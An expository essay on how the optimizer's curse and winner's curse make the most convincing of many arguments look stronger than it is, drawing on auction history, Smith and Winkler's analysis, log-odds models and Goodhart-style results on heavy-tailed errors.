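# The optimizer's curse when choosing the most convincing argument

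## The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worse than its estimate, even when each individual estimate is unbiased. Most writing about it concerns investments, but it can also affect a choice between arguments. Suppose a student has to explain why the Roman Republic fell. She writes down twenty arguments, each for a different explanation, rates how convincing each one is, and keeps the one with the highest rating.

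Her marks are imperfect. She misses a gap in one argument and marks another too low because she worded it clumsily. Even if these mistakes cancel out across all twenty arguments, the top mark will on average be too high, because an argument reaches the top partly by being good and partly by having flaws that she failed to notice. This happens without any wishful thinking on her part, and the argument she keeps may well still be the best of the twenty.

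### Oil leases and jars of coins

Oil companies experienced the effect before it had a name. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won almost everything it bid on at a government sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and was then short of money for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, told the story to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. The company first overcorrected. Its geologists, geophysicists and bidding researchers each lowered the numbers without knowing that the others were doing the same, and the company bought nothing. It later settled on bidding about 30 percent of what it thought a lease was worth.

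*Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations* (Capen, Clapp and Campbell, 1971) introduced the term "winner's curse". The economist Richard Thaler explained the reasoning to a wider audience in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). A tract of seabed is worth about the same to every company, but the companies' experts disagree about how much oil is under it. Some guess far too high and some far too low. The company with the highest guess tends to bid the most, so it tends to win and is then disappointed by the lease. Thaler separates a harsh version of the curse, in which the winner pays more than the prize is worth, from a mild one, in which the prize is worth less than the winner estimated. A company can suffer the mild version and still make a profit, and this is the version that applies to arguments.

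Auctioning a jar of coins can reproduce the harsh version of the winner's curse. Thaler describes 48 sealed-bid auctions that Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held among MBA students in Boston, for jars that were each worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The winners therefore overpaid by $2.01 on average, even though the students' average guess was too low.

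The curse also gets worse with more competitors, and bidders seem to miss this. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a bidder who had beaten 50 rivals should feel "ill." In John Kagel and Dan Levin's laboratory auctions, groups of three to five bidders typically earned about 65 percent of the profit that theory predicts for rational players. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, where theory predicts a profit of $4.68. They had bid more aggressively against more rivals, when they should have bid more cautiously.

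Evidence from real lease sales is mixed. Thaler reports one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 in which the companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value, and 62 percent of the leases were dry. A second analysis of the same sales, with a lower discount rate and other assumptions about prices, found that the companies would have made money even without the later rise in oil prices. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders in that analysis would have earned more by scaling all their bids down. The statistical argument has stronger support than the historical claim. Oren and Williams (1975), in *On Competitive Bidding*, built a formal model to test Capen's hypothesis and found that it held in the model under much more general conditions than he and his colleagues had described.

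### From auctions to a single decision maker

In an auction, many people estimate the value of one prize, whereas the student is one person estimating many things. In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March published a paper on this second case. They described "postdecision surprise", the difference between the chosen option's actual value and the decision maker's estimate of it, and expected it to be unpleasant on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its present name in *The Optimizer's Curse* and complained that their own field, decision analysis, had not properly understood it.

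Their smallest example has two options of equal worth. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one unit. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one estimate is too high. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by one unit three times out of four and underestimated by one unit the fourth time, for an average overestimate of half a unit. If the two estimates always err together, both high or both low, the bias disappears because choosing between them no longer favours an overestimate.

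The better-known example has three options, all worth zero. Their estimates are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of one. An estimate picked at random is zero on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, and all of that is error. The error scales with the standard deviation, so if an analyst's estimates of three equally good projects have a standard deviation of $10,000, the project with the highest estimate will be worth $8,500 less than its estimate on average.

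All three options in this example are worth the same, so the decision maker loses nothing by taking the one that looks best. The error is in the value reported for the chosen option.

### Why the errors do not average out

Bell curves make the sums easy, but the result does not depend on them. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that takes a single line. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best". They may or may not be the same option. Then:

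estimate(chosen) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than the best one, so replacing true(chosen) with true(best) can only lower the difference or leave it unchanged. The second step holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. Averaged over all the ways the estimates might have come out, the last expression is zero, because the best option is the same however the estimates fall and its estimate is unbiased. The first expression, which is the error in the chosen option's estimate, is never smaller than the last, so its average cannot be negative.

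The argument holds for any number of options and any error distribution, even if the errors are not independent. It allows the average error to be exactly zero, but *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) shows that the average is strictly above zero if there is any chance of choosing an option other than the best.

### The 2007 correction

With three options, the expected disappointment is greatest when their true values are equal. Smith and Winkler also simulated how fast it shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. They spaced the true values equally, for example at −1, 0 and 1, and kept the standard deviation of the estimates at one. Their published figures were wrong. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the mistake, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed it to a simulation error and gave new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.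 With true values one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published.

| Distance between true values | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The effect still fades, but much more slowly than the original paper suggests. At a distance of one unit, the decision maker finds the best option almost three times out of four, but the winning estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation. Anyone who relies on the 2006 figures will underestimate the problem in the intermediate cases that are likely to matter in practice.

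The wrong column is still useful because it very probably shows the middle term of the proof, which is the winning estimate minus the value of the best available option, rather than the value of the chosen one. If so, the gap between the two columns is the average amount the decision maker loses by not choosing the best option. The row for a distance of two fits this reading. The decision maker chooses wrongly 8 percent of the time there, nearly always by taking the runner-up, which is two units worse. The average loss is therefore 0.16, which is also the difference between 0.21 and 0.05.

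The table shows that a large overestimate is poor evidence of a bad choice. At a distance of zero, the estimate is too high by 0.85, but the choice is no worse than the best available. At a distance of one, the estimate is too high by 0.54, and the choice is on average 0.32 worse than the best available. At a distance of two, both numbers are small. As the options spread out, the overestimate shrinks steadily, while the average loss from choosing wrongly rises from zero and then falls.

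The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, writing that the optimizer's decisions are not necessarily bad, but a naive estimate of their results is too optimistic. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the decision maker knows nothing else about the options, choosing the highest is still right. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats overestimation of the winner's value and regret over the choice as separate problems, and finds that the best correction depends on which of them the decision maker cares about. Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what is typical, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable.

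### How much of real disappointment is selection

Cost overruns can come from choosing whichever alternative looks best, as well as from optimism or dishonesty in the original estimates, which people usually blame. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated the share due to each in 5,610 transport infrastructure decisions from 2000 to 2014. Each decision had between 1 and 33 alternatives, and the overruns totaled $2.77 billion. The researchers attributed only about 24 percent of that total to biased estimates and the rest to selection.

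That split deserves some caution because nobody observes what the rejected alternatives would have cost, so the two researchers had to infer it from a statistical model. But they also show that the usual method of comparing estimates with outcomes for the chosen projects alone tends to blame the estimators too much. Similarly, if the student later finds that her favourite argument was weaker than she thought, that alone does not show that she is a poor judge of arguments.

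### A scale for arguments

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, applied the idea to something close to an argument. A charity evaluator receives a complex analysis that gives one cause an astronomical expected value, and feels skeptical. Muehlhauser argued that some skepticism is justified when that cause has the highest estimate among the options. Expected value is already a number, but measuring the error in an argument's apparent strength requires a unit of strength, and probability theory has a convenient one.

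A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. Suppose a man wakes up with a credence of 0.2 that it rained overnight. His odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. He then sees that the street is wet, which he thinks has a probability of 0.8 if it rained and 0.2 if it didn't (street cleaners sometimes come by). The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false, which here is 4. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 1 to 1, or a credence of 0.5. Then he notices that the roof of his car is wet too, which he thinks is three times as probable if it rained. His odds rise to 3 to 1 and his credence to 0.75.

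Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they turn this multiplication into addition. The man's log-odds start at −1.39. The street adds 1.39, which brings them to 0, and the car adds 1.10. Adding these values is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once he knows whether it rained, seeing one doesn't help him predict the other. A cleaning truck that sprayed both the street and the car would break this independence.

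Log-odds are suitable for measuring arguments because a given piece of evidence produces the same shift wherever a person starts. The wet car took the man from 0.5 to 0.75. It would take someone already at 0.9 only to about 0.96, but the shift in log-odds is 1.10 in both cases. Mistakes can be measured on the same scale. If the man takes the likelihood ratio to be 4 when a careful check would have given 2, he has overrated the evidence by 0.69.

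The three-option example also applies to arguments. Suppose a reader judges three arguments for three different claims, and none of the arguments should change anyone's credence. The reader's errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one in log-odds. The argument that seems strongest will, on average, seem to justify a shift of 0.85 in log-odds, which is enough to take someone from even odds to a credence of 0.70.

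## What it means for an argument to look stronger than it is

The optimizer's curse requires a quantity with a true value, an estimate that varies around that value, and a choice based on the estimate. Bidding on an oil lease involves all three. Arguments clearly involve the last two, because people misjudge arguments and keep the ones that impress them. The oil under a lease is there whether or not anyone drills, but it is less obvious that an argument has a true strength apart from how strong people find it.

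### True force, apparent force and judging error

The true force of an argument, v, is the shift in log-odds that it would deserve after flawless scrutiny. Its apparent force, a, is the shift that the reasoner thinks it deserves. The judging error, e, is the difference between them, so

a = v + e

Suppose a chess player thinks she has an even chance of winning. A friend suggests sacrificing a knight and explains what would follow. She decides the sacrifice raises her chances to 0.9, so the friend's argument has an apparent force of 2.20. A perfect check of the argument would have justified only 0.8, so its true force is 1.39. Her judging error is the difference, 0.81.

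If arguments do have a true force, the curse applies to them too, because Ben-Haim's one-line proof still works with apparent force in place of the estimate and true force in place of the true value. Choosing adds no bias if a reader overrates every argument by the same amount, as with the two options whose estimates always err together. If her errors instead vary around an average of 0.5, she will on average overrate her favourite by more than 0.5.

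### Arguments that bring no new evidence

The wet street was a new observation, and its likelihood ratio measured its force. The chess player's friend gave her no new observation, since she could already see every piece on the board. It still seems reasonable for her credence to change. The statistician I. J. Good called a credence that changes through thought alone a "dynamic probability" and discussed it in connection with computer chess. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, so it does not allow for such changes.

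On one view, the true force of an argument depends on what an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would conclude. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser similarly defined the "true" expected value of an option as the figure a person would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, whereas the executive in his example has only three months and $50,000.

This definition needs two changes before it fits arguments. First, true force should depend only on the evidence the reasoner already has, but unlimited money could buy new observations, such as those from a test well. Second, and more seriously, an ideal chess player would already have seen the sacrifice, so hearing about it would not change her credence. By that standard, every argument that brings no new evidence has a true force of zero.

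The solution is to define true force as the shift in belief that this player should make if she checked her friend's analysis without a mistake but knew no more than before about anything else. A likelihood ratio can also express this force. It is the probability of someone finding an argument of this kind that survives checking if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if the claim is false. An argument can therefore be free of mistakes and still have almost no force. For example, a lawyer can nearly always find something true to say in a client's favour, so hearing it should hardly move a jury.

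### Whether a credence can be wrong

Some people would reject the idea that an argument has a true force. Phillips (1970), in *The ‘true probability’ problem*, argued that scientists should give up the idea of a "true" or "objective" probability. He described a probability judgement as a feeling of uncertainty that a person's internal decision processes turn into a number. In his view, memory and experience can affect the number, but it cannot be wrong. If he is right, it is hard to see how a shift from one such number to another could be wrong, and an argument would have no true force to overrate.

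*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) defended a modest kind of true probability that avoids much of this objection. A person's "true" probabilities are the coherent credences, those that obey the laws of probability, behind the numbers the person states. They may differ from someone else's. The stated numbers are imperfect measurements of them, like a surveyor's readings of angles that don't quite fit together.

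To show how this goes wrong, one of the three estimated how another would die. The probabilities were 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for an unnatural death. One of these has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.95. The estimates also made heart failure 1.22 times as probable as cancer. That ratio should have stayed the same when the same person assumed a natural death, but it rose to 1.32.

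We can know before the death that some of these numbers are wrong, which is a good reply to Phillips. Even if a single credence is beyond criticism, several credences can contradict each other, and an argument always involves several because it links premises to a conclusion.

In one version of the model, a person's stated log-odds equal the true log-odds plus an error that follows a bell curve centred on zero. This has the same structure as a = v + e, but for credences instead of shifts. Lindley and colleagues chose log-odds partly because people judge probabilities more precisely near 0 or 1, where a given error in log-odds changes a credence less.

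The model also separates errors in stating a credence from the quality of the credence itself. A perfectly coherent forecaster can give rain a probability of 0.8 and see a dry day. Similarly, someone can judge an argument's force exactly right and still believe something false.

It is hard to say who should estimate the errors. Lindley and colleagues assigned this to a perfectly coherent investigator, who might be another side of the same person. But if people are incoherent, the investigator's judgements may need correcting too, and so on without end. Lindley and colleagues admitted that the regress stops only if someone assumes coherence at some point, but they thought it reasonable to suppose that a fallible person can find her own inconsistencies in a more reflective mood, perhaps with pencil and paper.

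That may be enough to define true force, but not to measure it. Repeating the judgement helps less than repeating a measurement with a ruler, because people remember their earlier answers. A student who rereads her favourite argument may well miss the same gap again.

Coherence is also too weak a standard for measuring an argument's true force. A reader who overlooks a gap in a proof may not hold the correct credence even implicitly. Flawless scrutiny would change what she believes, so the standard should be closer to Muehlhauser's, which assumes unlimited time and computing power.

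### A proof, a forecast and a moral argument

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood found a gap in 1890. Suppose a reader in 1885 gave the theorem even odds before reading the proof and a probability of 0.99 afterwards. The proof's apparent force for her was 4.6. Its true force was much smaller, though perhaps not zero, because Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. She had greatly overrated the argument, but its conclusion was true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976.

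A valid proof justifies certainty, which in log-odds is infinitely far from any other credence, so a careful reader who stops at 0.99 has underrated the proof by an infinite amount. The simplest fix is to cap credences, for example by treating all those above 0.9999 as equal, which limits log-odds to about 9.2. Even then, errors about proofs will not follow a bell curve, because most will probably be small and a few will be enormous.

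Arguments from probable premises fit the definition better. Lindley and colleagues discussed the probability of a major energy crisis in the United States, which a person can calculate by considering whether there will be an oil embargo. Suppose a man gives an embargo a probability of 0.3, and a crisis a probability of 0.8 if there is an embargo and 0.1 if there isn't. His credence in a crisis should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. But he has just read a vivid account of how an embargo would lead to a crisis, and it has raised his credence from 0.2 to 0.6. The account's apparent force is 1.79. If he would keep his three probabilities after scrutiny, its true force is 0.59, so he has overrated it by about 1.2. Another reader with different background knowledge might reasonably choose different probabilities, so the account's true force can vary between readers.

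The definition is hardest to apply to moral arguments. Suppose a woman reads that she should care as much about a stranger's child abroad as about a neighbour's child, because distance makes no moral difference. She judges that premise by how plausible it feels. If there are moral facts, the definition still applies, but she has no independent way to check whether her intuition matches them.

If there are no moral facts, part of the definition still applies. The argument may rely on ordinary factual claims, such as that aid reaches the child, and she can be wrong about those. She can also miss an invalid step, or a consequence of the principle that she would refuse to accept. But there would be no fact about how much weight her bare intuition deserves.

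Stable endorsement after reflection can partly fill this gap. True force would then be the change in a reader's attitude that remains after she has learned the relevant facts, heard the best replies and had time to think. Apparent force would be the change she expects to keep when she first reads the argument. If she picks the moral argument that impresses her most out of twenty, the change that lasts will on average be smaller than she expected, because of the optimizer's curse.

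This replacement has limits. Her final view might depend on whether she hears the case for impartiality or the case for loyalty first. If so, there is no single true force, and the difference between the two results is not a judging error. Stability is also a poor test by itself, because years in a sect can produce very stable convictions. She has to decide which kinds of reflection she trusts, and she may misjudge that too. Stable endorsement works best when the kinds of reflection she would accept lead to roughly the same result.

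### Where judging errors come from

An argument can look stronger than it is for many reasons. Some common ones are:

- **A hidden premise is false.** "The patients took the medicine and recovered, so it works" assumes that they would not have recovered anyway.
- **A word changes its meaning.** "Laws need a lawgiver, and nature has laws" uses "laws" for commands and then for regularities.
- **The reader doesn't know the best rebuttal.** The case for a new road looks better to someone who has never heard that new roads can attract more traffic.
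- **The same evidence counts twice.** Three newspapers may all have copied one agency's report.
- **Good writing passes for good evidence.** A detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one, even though each extra detail is another thing that could be false.

A reader can also underrate an argument, for example by accepting a mistaken rebuttal. But overlooking a flaw makes an argument look stronger than it is, so she may well overrate arguments on average even before she chooses one. Choosing the most convincing argument then adds to this average error.

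### Argument overfitting

Some errors of judgment are peculiar to one person. *Inquisitive vs. adversarial rationality*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name gb, argues that this makes it risky for people to search for their own arguments. The post compares a judge who investigates a case personally with one who hears only what the two sides present. The judge who investigates will tend to find evidence whose flaws match the judge's own biases, while evidence that other people selected is unlikely to suit those biases.

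The post's analogy is an AI that recognizes pictures of cats. It may sort ordinary photographs accurately but produce something that looks like noise when asked for the most typical cat possible. gb later called the same problem in people "argument overfitting", after the tendency of statistical models to fit quirks in their data that don't appear elsewhere. The argument that a person finds most persuasive may fit that person's biases and persuade nobody else.

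The weaker form of this claim follows from a = v + e. Suppose true force and judging error follow bell curves of equal width, and two readers make independent errors. If one reader rates an argument 3 units above the typical argument, the other will on average rate it 1.5 units above, so it should still impress the second reader more than most arguments do.

For the favourite to persuade nobody else, most errors would have to be small and a few enormous, as they are with proofs. An argument with a fairly high rating would then usually be good, while an extremely high rating would usually result from a blunder. The cat picture is plausibly such a case, because a search through all possible images can find ones that the AI badly misjudges. A person thinking up arguments may not search that widely. Other people can also make the same error, as mathematicians did when they accepted Kempe's proof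 for a decade.

The legal comparison is weaker. A commenter pointed out that German judges investigate the facts themselves and asked for evidence that their rulings are more biased than those of British or American judges. gb replied that legal systems had generally moved away from the inquisitorial model, but did not provide that evidence. Another commenter objected that people outside a courtroom rarely have much reason to present the best case for their side, so someone who only listens may never hear it.

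gb then narrowed the advice. Looking a little beyond mainstream arguments is fine, but anyone who holds a view mainly for reasons that very few people know about is "very likely wrong." That may be a fair guess about most such views, since few people have had a chance to find the flaws. It can't be a rule for every case, because a correct new argument also starts out with very few people knowing it. Before 1890 hardly anyone except Heawood knew what was wrong with Kempe's proof. He published a map on which Kempe's method failed, and other mathematicians could check it for themselves.

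## How the overstatement grows as more conclusions are considered

Suppose a newspaper columnist wants to defend one surprising claim this week. She has a list of n claims, each with one argument in its favour, and she gave every claim even odds before reading its argument. She will adopt the claim whose argument convinces her most. The claims compete for her column, though more than one of them could be true. (Several arguments about a single claim would be a different problem, because she could combine them.)

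A reader might trust her less after hearing that she considered a thousand claims instead of ten. A simple model shows how much less trust is justified.

### The normal model

Suppose the true force v of the arguments on her list follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σv. A typical argument should then leave her view unchanged, while some should move her towards their claim and others away from it. Suppose also that her error e in judging an argument follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σe, and is independent of v. Knowing how good an argument is then doesn't help to predict how badly she will misjudge it.

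The winner's average strength then follows in three steps:

1. Apparent force is a = v + e. The variances of independent quantities add up, so a follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(σv² + σe²).
2. Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The winner's apparent force is then m·√(σv² + σe²) on average.
3. True force and error contribute to a high rating in proportion to their variances. On average, a fraction σv²/(σv² + σe²) of any argument's apparent force is therefore true force, and the rest is error.

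Multiplying the second result by each fraction in the third gives

true force of the winner = m·σv²/√(σv² + σe²)

overstatement = m·σe²/√(σv² + σe²)

In Smith and Winkler's example, the three options are equally good, so σv is zero and the winner's lead is entirely error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case for decisions based on data, in which every decision rule performs equally well but the optimized rule still appears to bring a gain.

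The number of claims, n, enters these formulas only through m, which is 1.54 for 10 claims, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. There is no simple exact formula for m, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n up to 100 million. The double logarithm makes m grow very slowly, so it is only about 4.9 for a million claims.

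### From ten claims to a thousand

If both standard deviations are 1, half of the winner's apparent force is error. The credences in the table start from even odds.

| Claims considered | Apparent force of the winner | True force of the winner | Credence she reports | Credence that is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 90% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 97% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 99% | 91% |
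| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 99.9% | 97% |

The wider search did find a better argument. The correct odds are about 3 to 1 for the winner among ten claims and about 10 to 1 for the winner among a thousand. But the columnist reports odds of about 9 to 1 in the first case and 98 to 1 in the second, so she overstates them by factors of about 3 and 10.

The third step of the derivation does not contain n, so a reader who knows her rating and both standard deviations learns nothing more about the argument's true force from the number of arguments she considered. If she rates an argument at 3, its true force is 1.5 on average, whether it beat nine rivals or 999. A wider search increases the overstatement because it finds arguments with higher ratings, and the overstatement is on average half the rating.

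With equal standard deviations, the chance that she has overrated the winner is exactly n/(n + 1), which is 10 in 11 for ten claims and 1,000 in 1,001 for a thousand. By symmetry, the winning argument has the same chance of truly favouring its claim, so with many claims she can be almost sure both that it does and that she has overrated it.

As she considers more arguments, her choice can improve and still fall further behind the best one available. Among ten arguments, the best is worth 1.54 and she chooses one worth 1.09. Among a thousand, the best is worth 3.24 and her choice is worth 2.29. *Valuing Winners* calls this gap regret, and here it grows from 0.45 to 0.95.

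Improving her judgement helps more than considering more claims. If she halved her errors, to a standard deviation of 0.5, the best-looking of ten arguments would be worth 1.38, and she would overrate it by only 0.34. Without that improvement, she would have to consider about 24 claims to find an equally good argument, and she would overrate it by 1.38.

Even odds are a high starting point if only one claim on the list can be true. With a thousand equally probable explanations of one event, each starts at 1 in 1,000. Leaving aside the arguments for the other explanations, her credence in the explanation with the most convincing argument would rise to about 9 percent when it should be 1 percent. She would not feel certain, but she would still overstate the odds by a factor of 10.

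The overstatement occurs even when she considers only one argument, if she adopts the claim only when the argument convinces her. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate an example in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Suppose an argument has a true force of −1 and her errors have a standard deviation of 1. Her errors average zero over all such arguments, but 1.53 over those she accepts.

### Errors that all the arguments share

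Suppose every argument on the columnist's list relies on the same crime statistics, and these exaggerate the problem. She then overrates all the arguments by the same amount, c, and choosing between them adds nothing to it. If σi is the standard deviation of the errors that differ between arguments, then

overstatement = c + m·σi²/√(σv² + σi²)

Suppose half of the variance in her errors is shared across all the arguments. Among a thousand claims, the overstatement from selection falls from 2.29 to 1.32, and the winner's true force rises from 2.29 to 2.65, because the ranking is more accurate. But if the shared error in the statistics makes every argument look 0.5 stronger than it is, she overrates the winner by 1.82 in total. That 0.5 is the same however many claims she considers, and she cannot discover it by comparing the arguments with each other.

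Shared errors leave the choice of argument unchanged only if every argument has them. If half of the claims rely on the crime statistics, an error that favors those claims moves them all up the list together, and the winner is more likely to be one of them.

Hu and Tang tested a model with both kinds of error on AI language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction. The procedure kept the version that scored best on a small set of questions, if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang then measured the true improvement on 600 other questions. About half of the variance in the errors was common to all four versions, because they were scored on the same questions and compared with the same current instruction.

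The average predictions were close for changes made in the first round. With 16 questions in the small set, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 percentage points, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they were too high by 3.2 points, against a predicted 3.8. Predictions for single settings were sometimes several points off (12.9 against a predicted 7.0 in one case). Choosing a rewritten instruction resembles choosing an argument in that each option has a true value, its score contains an error, and the option with the highest score is chosen. The bell curve worked less well where a few rewrites were disastrous, and it made the scores look more reliable than they were.

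### When the choice itself gets worse

So far, a longer list has always led the columnist to a better argument. That can change if she judges some kinds of argument much less reliably than others.

Suppose she considers 100 familiar claims about schools and traffic and 100 exotic claims about the far future. True force has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Her errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar claims and 3 for the exotic ones.

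| | Best-looking familiar argument | Best-looking exotic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent force | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| True force | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Credence she reports | 94% | 99.96% |
| Credence that is due | 90% | 69% |

She will almost always choose an exotic claim, and it will usually be the worse choice. Adding the exotic claims to her list lowers the true force of her choice by about 1.4 units and leads her to report near-certainty when she should report 69 percent. Even with only ten exotic claims alongside the 100 familiar ones, an exotic claim would win almost nine times out of ten. Searching through more exotic claims would hardly help, since she would need nearly a trillion of them before the most convincing one was truly as strong as the familiar winner.

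A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is labeled accurately. Nine others each contain 45 coins, but the number on each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. When the commenter generated the labels at random, the highest was 60. Anyone who chose that box would get 45 coins instead of 50.

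If the columnist knows which claims are exotic, she can avoid the mistake by multiplying familiar ratings by 0.8 and exotic ones by 0.1 before she compares them. These are the fractions of apparent force that are true force in each group. The mistake is harder to avoid if she cannot tell the groups apart. With equal numbers of both, the average true force falls from 0.78 for an argument she rates at 2 to 0.43 for one she rates at 4, because the higher-rated argument almost certainly comes from the group she judges badly.

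Charity donors may face the same problem. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on top performers whose extreme results are a sign of unreliability. If reliability varies enough between the options, the one with the highest estimate will predictably be the wrong choice. The commenter worries that donors are much less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. A comparison would then tend to favour the cause whose estimate is less reliable. Whether it does depends on how large the difference in reliability is, which can't be determined from the model.

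Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the general point in a comment on Richard Ngo's post about debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He split a proxy, meaning a measure that stands in for what someone wants, into its underlying value and its divergence from that value. Choosing the item with the highest proxy selects for both. If value has a variance of 1 and divergence a variance of 10, an item that scores 11 has, on average, a value of 1 and a divergence of 10. Its value is still higher than a typical item's, which is zero.

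Yudkowsky then asked what happens if the divergence varies more in some places than in others. His example is an early search engine that looks for omelet recipes by counting how often a page contains the word "omelet". On ordinary pages this works fairly well. But among all possible pages, the highest counts belong to those that repeat "omelet" over and over, and spammers soon had a reason to write them. The wider the range of pages, the more likely it is to include some on which the count is a terrible guide. (Yudkowsky also draws a conclusion about the limits of human judgement, which needs further assumptions.)

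The columnist can be misled just by including a kind of argument that she judges badly, even if nobody writes exotic arguments to fool her the way the spammers designed their pages.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Occasional blunders can also make a wider search backfire. Suppose the columnist's errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.5, but one judgement in a hundred is a blunder that makes an argument look 10 units stronger. With ten claims, the chance of at least one blunder is about 10 percent, and the winner's true force averages 1.25. With a hundred claims, the chance rises to 63 percent. If she makes any blunders, one of the arguments they inflate will almost certainly win, so the winner's average true force falls to 0.98.

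With a thousand claims, the average recovers to about 1.35. About ten of the arguments then contain blunders, all of the same size, and the best of those ten tends to be chosen. If blunders had no typical size, the average might never recover, because considering more claims would keep turning up bigger blunders.

Distributions of this second kind are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. On a bell curve, fewer than 1 percent of values at least 4 standard deviations above the average are also at least 5 above it. In a Pareto distribution where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, more than half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

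This makes the largest error grow much faster. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula for the median of the largest value in a Pareto sample. For the distribution just described, that median is 2.5 for 10 draws, 11.3 for 1,000 and 113 for a million. For a bell curve, the average largest value is 1.5, 3.2 and 4.9 for the same numbers of draws.

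Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what such errors do to the quality of the choice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Applied to arguments, their theorem makes these assumptions:

- True force and error are independent.
- True force has a finite average.
- The errors are heavy-tailed, in a slightly stricter sense than the one above.
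- Extreme values of true force are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

As the threshold for apparent force rises, the average true force of the arguments above it returns to the average of all arguments. In the limit, the columnist would do no better on average than if she picked a claim at random, although she would be almost certain that her chosen claim was true. A companion theorem covers errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential curve, as those of a bell curve do. With such errors, the average true force of the selected arguments grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true force has no upper limit.

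*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, explains the difference. On a bell curve, each further unit is harder to reach than the last, so a very high total most likely combines a fairly high true force with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, a very high total most likely comes from an ordinary argument and a single enormous error. A commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" because an average result only returns a person to the start. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill when it learns a new one.

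True force can also be heavy-tailed, since some arguments are decisive. If its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the errors, the result reverses, and extreme ratings almost entirely reflect true force. If both tails are equally heavy, an extreme rating is equally likely to be almost all true force or almost all error. For example, a startling new proof may be either a breakthrough or a mistake. Halving its apparent force would then be correct on average but far off in nearly every case.

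Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied the true value of the best-looking of n options, assuming that true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, the chosen option's value keeps rising towards that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the average. With heavier tails, it returns to the average, so if considering a moderate number of options beats choosing at random, there is a best number to consider, and going beyond it makes the choice worse.

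The number of options at which the choice starts to get worse can be very large. In simulations of up to 512 options, the choice improved and then got worse when the errors had very heavy tails. When the tails were only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, the choice was still improving at 512 options, although theory says it must eventually get worse. So a person who has found better and better arguments so far can't conclude that a longer search will keep helping.

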